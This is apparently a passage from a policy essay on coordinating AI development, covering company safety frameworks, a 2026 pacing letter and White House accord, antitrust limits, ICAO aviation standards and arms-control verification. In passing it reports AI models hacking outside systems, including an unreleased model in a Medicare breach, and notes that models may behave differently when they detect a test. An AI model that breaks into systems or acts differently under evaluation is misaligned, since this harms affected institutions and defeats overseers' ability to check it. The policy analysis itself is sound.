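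Four more companies signed later. By March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, one of which was a draft. This was progress, since only a few frameworks had existed before Seoul, but some signatories missed the deadline and suffered no penalty. The companies also disagreed with outsiders about what they had promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its commitments, while Google said it was honoring them.

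The promise not to build a model that was too dangerous said nothing about rivals. The companies' own frameworks do:

- *OpenAI's* Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.
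- *Google DeepMind's* Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. It reasons that precautions have much less value to society if only some developers take them.
- *Anthropic's* Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause on its own with a weaker one. It would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

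These exceptions make sense in an assurance game, where holding back alone is the worst result. They are also defensible because withholding a dangerous ability may protect very few people if a careless developer already offers it.

But the exceptions mostly allow companies to do less when rivals are careless, without requiring them to match rivals that are more careful. One company's weaker safeguards could justify a second company in weakening its own, and then a third. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would slow this process but might not stop it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's system is dangerous and inadequately safeguarded, and competitive pressure could easily influence that judgment.

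A company could instead commit to restraint when others behave well, as OpenAI did in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, but if two companies adopted clauses like this and let an outsider judge, they would have something close to a mutual promise.

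A California law, SB 53, gives companies' safety commitments some legal force. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the companies still write the frameworks, so a company that used an exception in its own framework might be obeying the law.

### A call for a slower pace

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked for more than individual promises. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace deliberately.

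The letter asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, which made it easier for people who disagreed about the danger to sign. Stan (2026) reported on it on July 28 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

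On September 12 Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models show many of those dangers, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

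Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. The arrangement resembles the nuclear institute's inspections, except that the evaluators would stay rather than visit every two years, and so far each company decides whether to let them in.

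Within hours, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them named a speed or a date. Berkowitz notes that the companies had not yet shown they agreed on what "slow" meant.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, much of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), asks each company for four layers of control:

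1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

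The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that lawmakers might eventually make the four layers compulsory.

Covering training is an improvement, because the Medicare breach involved a model that OpenAI had never released. A board committee could also make it harder for executives to ignore bad news. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

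The accord still lacks much of what gave the nuclear institute its influence. Each company arranges its own auditor, so there is no common inspector and no ratings to compare. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. It also does not limit the speed of development, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments at least agreed to stop if a model was too dangerous, and they came from several countries. The accord's six companies are all American and do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

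Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The nuclear utilities policed themselves too, but a regulator could close their plants. The vice president also praised working with the AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei described the accord to reporters as only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

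### Amodei's proposed law and the charge of capture

In November, Amodei asked for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules for pacing frontier AI development. Under his outline, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what he called first steps toward voluntarily following the other principles.

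Sacks considers such proposals attempts at regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve its interests, often by burdening smaller competitors. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, writing that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He made the same charge against the November plan, according to the December Axios story *AI leaders beg*.

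The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a new one can. A rule that slows everyone equally also tends to preserve the position of the leading companies, including Anthropic.

Some details of the plan count against the charge. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should generally be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. The proposals are also aimed at the few developers of the most powerful models. This limits the burden on small companies, but it could still discourage newcomers from reaching the frontier.

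Companies can propose good rules out of self-interest. The nuclear utilities founded their institute partly to save their own industry, and it probably made reactors safer. It is more useful to ask who would write the rules and whether a new company could afford to follow them than to guess at Amodei's motives.

Sacks's dare is a weak test of whether a company wants a common rule. A company that slows down alone may fall behind without making the others slow down, so it could refuse to do so and still want a rule that applies to everyone. If several companies agreed to slow down together, they could be breaking the law.

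### The competition-law obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, so safety benefits do not easily count in its favor.

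A national society of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. It held that Congress had chosen competition, so people who thought competition was dangerous in their industry had to take that argument to Congress.

Antitrust authorities have good reason to distrust rivals who agree not to outdo each other. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case was settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger it. But a court would still see competitors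 agreeing to limit how quickly their products improve.

The legal risk depends on what the companies do together:

| Action | Position under US competition law |
|---|---|
| One company decides by itself to slow down | Generally lawful |
| Companies jointly ask for a law that would slow them all | Generally protected as political speech |
| Companies agree on safety tests or controls | Usually judged under the rule of reason |
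| Companies agree to limit training or delay releases | Serious risk of being illegal |
| The government orders all of them to slow down | No agreement between companies needed |

Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards work, and that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei acknowledges some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

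Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue under antitrust law, although a favorable answer does not stop states or customers from suing. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defense under antitrust law. The government used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but using it to hold production back would be new. An exemption should be narrow, since companies that meet to discuss the pace of research could easily start discussing prices or customers.

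Legal permission would not bring Chinese developers into the agreement. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. On this view, a private agreement among American companies could gain some time for safety research, but only as much as their lead allowed.

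## How countries come to share technical rules

American AI companies would risk breaking the law if they agreed to limit development, but a government can hold every competitor in its territory to one rule. Competitors abroad will follow it only if their own governments adopt it too, or if they want to sell in the first country's market. Governments sometimes adopt common rules voluntarily. In 2011 Russia switched its upper airspace from meters to feet because most airliners already measured altitude in feet, and converting at the border was tedious and error-prone.

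Suppose a country gains b for every other country that uses the same rule, and loses c by switching to it. When k others use the rule, switching is worthwhile if bk is greater than c. If b is 1 and c is 10, a country that switches when 5 others use the rule ends up 5 worse off, but one that switches when 30 others use it ends up 20 better off. After that it has no reason to switch back. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country does better by racing even when everyone else holds back.

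Units and radio phrases fit this description because nearly all their benefit comes from countries using the same ones, but safety rules fit it only partly. A country can copy another's aircraft maintenance law for almost nothing, then save money by not hiring inspectors to check that its airlines obey it. Civil aviation depends on both kinds of rule, and countries needed outside pressure to carry out the expensive ones.

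### A common system built on sovereignty

Delegates from 52 countries signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention, in December 1944, and it took effect in April 1947. Its first article recognizes that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. This sovereignty gives the common system much of its force, because a country can turn foreign aircraft away, so an airline that wants to land there has to satisfy its government. The Convention requires governments to accept each other's pilot licenses and airworthiness certificates, but only if the issuing country meets an international minimum.

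The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum technical rules for international aviation. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention. Panels of specialists draft most of them under an Air Navigation Commission, whose 19 members do not represent their countries, according to Flying's *Do You Know ICAO?* After consulting the member states, ICAO's 36-country Council votes on the draft, which needs a two-thirds majority. The process takes about two years. The United States is one of 11 Council members chosen for their "chief importance" in air transport.

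A standard then takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval, so a government that does nothing counts as agreeing, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*. Article 38 of the Convention requires a government that cannot or will not comply to notify ICAO immediately of the difference between its own practice and the standard, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. A country can thus keep its own rule without blocking everyone else's. Foreign pilots will know what to expect if its government notifies ICAO, but many governments fail to do so.

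The Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft but not those in military, customs or police service. Rivals could therefore share its rules without giving up any military advantage. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, during the Cold War.

### Why governments carry out the expensive rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot fine a government or ground an airline. For decades it had no regular way to find out whether governments did what they had promised. The United States started checking for itself in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines as ICAO's standards require. If a government fails the assessment, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

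ICAO made its own safety audits compulsory in 1999. Auditors ask each government hundreds of questions about its laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations, and ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers. The world average is around 70%, so governments leave much of the agreed work undone even in this unusually successful system. Since 2006 the European Union has also kept a list of airlines that may not fly to its airports, and it can ban every airline that a particular government supervises.

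After several crashes in Indonesia, the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating in April 2007, and the EU banned every Indonesian airline that July. The EU let the national carrier, Garuda, return in 2009, and the FAA restored the country's rating in 2016. In a 2017 audit, Indonesia scored about 80%, up from around 50% a few years earlier. The EU lifted the last of its bans in 2018. Indonesia probably had its own reasons to improve, since most of the victims were Indonesians, but the foreign bans gave it another.

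Governments often lose something by punishing another country, so each is tempted to leave the job to others. In this case, keeping unsafe planes out benefits the country that does it, because those planes would have carried its own citizens and flown over its cities. The United States and the EU could each act without permission from ICAO or from each other.

### What the rules can take credit for

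In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the worldwide airline death rate per passenger boarding.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

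Flying became about 39 times safer, but ICAO deserves only part of the credit. Risk had already fallen by almost three quarters before compulsory audits began. Jet engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and new instruments warned them of mountains and other planes. Airlines would have bought some of this equipment anyway.

Common rules probably did most to spread aviation safety improvements to countries that would otherwise have adopted them late. ICAO required large airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment from 2003, about ten years after the United States did. But sharing rules did not make flying equally safe everywhere. Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–2022 flying was about 36 times as risky in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, although all had the same ICAO standards. Much of that gap may come from poverty, bad weather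 or difficult terrain as well as weak supervision, so it does not measure the effect of supervision alone.

### What present arrangements require of AI developers

Governments have created many forums for AI since 2023 and very few duties.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 countries, and any company that sells AI there | Developers must document general-purpose models. For the most powerful, they must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents |
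| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Nothing yet, because it is not in force |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | 28 countries at the first, more than 80 at the latest | Nothing binding |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Nothing binding; members test models together |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Nothing binding; experts report and governments talk |
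| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | No limit on AI development in the proposal |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the American and European controls on airlines, because companies must follow its rules to gain access to a rich market. It covers any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever that company is based (law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order a developer to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase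 Begins*, 2026). A developer with €50 billion in worldwide sales could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The Act does not cover military AI, and it generally excludes research and testing done before a model's release. It would therefore have been poorly suited to dealing with the Medicare breach, which involved an internal model. The Commission's AI Office may also be too small to use its new powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

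In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to add a ban and postpone the rules for high-risk uses, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The rules for high-risk uses, in areas such as hiring and medical devices, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. The EU did not change its powers over general-purpose models.

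In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Once it is in force, governments may still choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to them directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". This flexibility can make the treaty easier to sign, but it can also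 mean that the treaty requires little of the companies that build frontier AI.

The AI summits drew more governments as they moved away from safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to commission a scientific report on it. The Seoul summit of 2024 produced the company promises described earlier. In February 2025, the organizers in Paris called their meeting an "action" summit instead of a safety summit. The United States refused to sign the final statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned against paralyzing the technology with regulation (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). In February 2026, India hosted an "impact" summit, where more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration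 mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

The network of national institutes does more technical work. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in November 2024. Its members have run the same tests on the same models and found that the results depend on details such as how testers word a prompt or translate a question. Governments need this work before they can accept each other's tests. But the institutes mostly need developers' permission to examine unreleased models, and China does not belong to the network. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

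The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The experts summarize evidence but are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue lets every country, including the many left out of the summits and institutes, discuss that evidence. Chatham House warns that consensus decisions at the UN may go no further than the least willing government accepts.

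China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China wanted it to help poorer countries acquire AI and to align national rules and technical standards more closely. The organization could matter even without binding powers, because countries that adopt Chinese models and training along with Chinese standards would find it expensive to switch later. It would also give governments another forum to choose from, and they could use the one with the least demanding requirements.

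### The case against one set of rules

Before ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, met in North Carolina in September 2026, a White House official said Washington would urge them not to create any new international AI bodies, according to Stan. Canada signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

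In their Innovation Ministerial Statement of September 2, the G20 ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while allowing international discussions. They also supported *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, under which governments should use existing rules for each industry where they can, write new ones only to fill gaps, and cooperate voluntarily. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that adopting the principles did not mean harmonizing legal systems or standardizing regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*).

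The ministers still supported international standards that set a required result and leave the method open. They also hoped AI could help countries compare standards and avoid testing the same product twice. The Chicago Convention shows that countries can keep their sovereignty and still adopt common safety standards. But the ministers left out the convention's next step, in which countries accept one another's approvals only when those approvals meet an agreed minimum. They relied instead on free competition to let consumers decide which models best meet their needs, which offers little protection to people harmed by a model they never chose.

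*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) makes a more developed case for variety in rules. Turobov and his colleagues analyzed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies and found that very different organizations had similar goals, such as accountability, data protection and security. Turobov argues that governments should ask whether foreign rules achieve "functional equivalence", meaning the same result by another method. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasizes officials who must authorize the use of AI, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Variety also means that if one institution fails or two governments quarrel, the others can carry on.

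Countries would find it much easier to accept each other's results than to rewrite their laws to match. But Turobov studied what organizations wrote, and similar goals on paper may lead to very different conduct, as they did in aviation. He also goes too far in claiming that the different approaches to transparency all let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. A notice that a bank used AI to refuse a loan does not let the customer challenge the refusal. Somebody has to check whether two rules are equivalent, and ICAO's auditors do roughly this for air safety.

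Aviation also provides good evidence for variety among regulators. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Indonesia's Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. Faulty readings from one sensor had led the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. The FAA, the US regulator, had certified the design, and under mutual recognition other regulators had largely relied on its judgment, so they approved the same flaw. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that. Regulators who could still act independently of the FAA helped contain the error.

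Suppose a safety test misses a dangerous AI model 20% of the time. If three regulators all use that test, the chance that they miss the model is still 20%. If they use three independent tests with the same miss rate, and any regulator can block the model everywhere, the chance that it gets through falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if each test also wrongly fails 10% of safe models, using three raises the share of safe models blocked from 10% to 27%. Real tests share methods and blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller, and no regulator can block a model everywhere today. Still, the example supports having countries agree on a common minimum standard and test for it in different ways.

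Uniform rules also give established companies a single target for lobbying. Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up by more than half in four years. It also reports that France and Germany persuaded the EU to weaken its requirements for the models that other AI products depend on. A global rule could extend its writers' influence to countries that had no part in writing it. Different rules in different countries offer only partial protection, since a large company can afford to lobby in many capitals and a small competitor may not be able to afford to comply with many different laws.

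A central agency with the power to inspect any data center or stop any training run could also be dangerous. It might serve its strongest members, or help governments suppress AI that their critics use. Several governments have misused Interpol's wanted-person notices to pursue political opponents abroad. Politics also affects ICAO, which has much less power than such an agency would. Taiwan has no seat there because China objects, even though Taiwan's main airport is one of the busiest in Asia.

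Countries also disagree about what AI should be allowed to do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Chinese rules for generative AI restrict content related to the "subversion of state power", while the EU's laws are meant to protect individual rights. A common rule on political speech would be either meaningless or oppressive. For this and other reasons, Carnegie expects several overlapping institutions, each with its own task and members. It acknowledges that this arrangement can leave gaps and let governments choose whichever forum suits them best.

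Most of these objections apply less strongly to dangers that cross borders. China and the European Union can disagree about censorship while both wanting to keep AI agents out of their hospitals' computers. Since one careless developer can account for most of the danger, countries could agree on minimum rules and remain free to demand more. Keeping those rules narrow would also give a central body less power to abuse and lobbyists less to capture. If the rules were badly designed, though, developers everywhere might do only what they required.

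### Does AI have what aviation had?

People who want an AI equivalent of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) assume that regulators could tell whether it was working. In aviation, this is fairly easy. Crashes are hard to hide, investigators recover the flight recorders, and people board planes more than four billion times in a normal year, so even a 1 in 13.7 million risk of death per boarding leads to about 300 deaths a year.

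Harm from AI agents could become measurable in the same way if companies reported every intrusion. OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach, so the present count is surely incomplete. There would be almost no global catastrophes to count. The chance of going 20 years without one would be 82% if the risk were 1% a year, and 98% if it were 0.1%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that a system was ten times safer, and regulators would have to learn from near misses.

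Aviation regulators also have tests they trust. A new airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and passengers must be able to leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using half the exits. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model will stay under human control. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and its abilities can change when a user gives it new tools. Even for more familiar risks, the EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. At ICAO's usual pace of two years per standard, a rule about a particular AI model would arrive after several newer models had replaced the one it covered. Rules about results, such as a deadline for reporting intrusions, would last longer.

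The commercial case for common safety rules is also weaker in AI than in aviation. An unsafe plane endangers the airline's own passengers and crew, and a crash can scare customers away from other airlines. Much of the harm from AI would fall on people who neither build nor use it. Like aircraft makers, though, AI developers would find a single approval accepted in many countries cheaper than dozens of separate ones. Regulators in a large market could offer such an approval to developers who pass a strict test, but they could not stop an open-weight model at the border as they can an unsafe plane.

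Countries could more easily share rules that mainly help AI systems and the people who encounter them recognize each other. The Chicago Convention requires every aircraft on an international flight to display its nationality and registration marks. AI agents could similarly carry a digital mark identifying the company responsible for them. Websites might admit marked agents more readily, which would give developers a reason to use the mark and other websites a reason to recognize it. An agent breaking into a system could still hide or forge its mark, so defenders would need another way to trace it.

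## How rivals can check that an agreement is kept

A limit on AI development would tempt each side to keep developing it in secret, so both would want verification, a way to check that the other is keeping its word. Countries keep to shared units and radio phrases without such checks, but they have inspected each other's missiles, uranium and chemical plants for decades, with mixed results.

### When cheating stops paying

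A country has no reason to cheat when

p × L > G.

Here G is what one side would gain by cheating successfully instead of complying. The chance that the other side would catch it in time is p, and L is how much worse off it would be if caught in time than if it got away with cheating.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each side, racing alone 5 and a mutual race 2. A side that cheats undetected therefore gains 1 over restraint. If the other side finds out in time and starts racing too, the cheat gets 2 instead of 5, a loss of 3. On average, cheating is worse than restraint if the chance of detection is above one in three. If racing alone were worth 10, the gain would be 6 and the loss 8, so the chance would have to be above three in four.

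Detection counts only if it comes early enough to act on. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but half of those too late, the chance of detecting a violation in time, p, is 45%. The victim must also be willing to respond. "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article by the American strategist Fred Iklé, warned that democracies might find a violation and do little about it.

False alarms leave less time to respond to real cheating. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, one of which is cheating, with a method that catches 90% of cheating sites and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. They can expect about 11 alarms, of which about 10 are false. A government would be foolish to abandon an agreement over one alarm, so it has to investigate further, and any real cheating can continue in the meantime.

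### What inspectors learn besides the answer

An inspector who could go anywhere without notice would catch almost any cheat, yet rivals seldom agree to such inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. A deal has to pass two tests:

- *Transparency.* Monitoring must detect secret arming often enough to deter it.
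- *Security.* Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

The first test sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum. Suppose deterring violations requires a 60% chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would also reveal enough to plan a successful strike. No deal is then possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

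In this model, inspections can make a deal impossible because they also expose other secrets kept in the same buildings. If they revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the state could open up until cheating became hopeless. A ban on producing plutonium is fairly easy to check, because reactors and reprocessing plants are large, few and slow. It would be much harder to check a ban on turning plutonium into bombs. That work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to search many military bases.

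Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that by then Saddam Hussein's government was only protecting itself, because it believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop. Because Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, the lack of evidence did not reassure American analysts, and the United States invaded in 2003.

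The same conflict arose between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s and between the superpowers in the Cold War. These arms races and the Iraq case account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The rivals also had other reasons to arm, so the figure indicates how often the problem has come up but doesn't measure how much spending it caused.

### Counting missiles

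Rivals can count some weapons from a distance. In the 1972 agreement known as SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each used its own satellites, rather than inspectors, to count the other's silos and submarines, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so the agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries spent the next decade fitting more of them to the missiles they were allowed.

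The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. They exchanged lists of where all these missiles were. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and could visit declared sites at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the treaty allowed the Americans to x-ray missile containers as they left the factory.

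Abolishing the missiles made inspection easier than limiting them would have, because a single missile in the wrong place proved a violation. Politics also mattered, since Soviet leaders had rejected inspections like these for decades before Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political upheaval at home can make arms control between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

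The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 13 years and ended in 2001. According to the US government, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile in 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made it public in 2014. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence detected the missile without inspectors, but it took years, and nothing the United States did afterward persuaded Russia to give the missile up.

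The START treaty of 1991 and then New START, which took effect in February 2011, covered long-range nuclear weapons. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Each country gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, updated the full list twice a year and notified the other of movements in between. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors chose a base and checked the list against what they found there. They could also choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts kept under covers. The covers eased the conflict between transparency and security because inspectors could learn the number of warheads but little about their design.

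The two countries carried out 328 such inspections before the Covid-19 pandemic halted them in March 2020. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the exchange of information in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. No inspector had caught either side exceeding the limits, but the inspections never resumed because of a dispute about something else.

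New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called the offer a "good idea" but never formally replied. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov then told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to negotiate until the two larger nuclear powers make cuts.

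Russia's offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The analyst Nikolai Sokov called such an arrangement largely symbolic for that reason, though he thought it would make the next few years slightly more predictable (Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Satellite images can still show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Either country could add warheads to existing missiles much faster than it could build new missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia might win a race to add warheads.

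Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia had no arms control dialogue by August. In November Trump, Putin and Xi jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Restarting inspections would also require people who know how to conduct them, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that Washington has cut funding at the agencies that employ such people.

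### Nuclear safeguards

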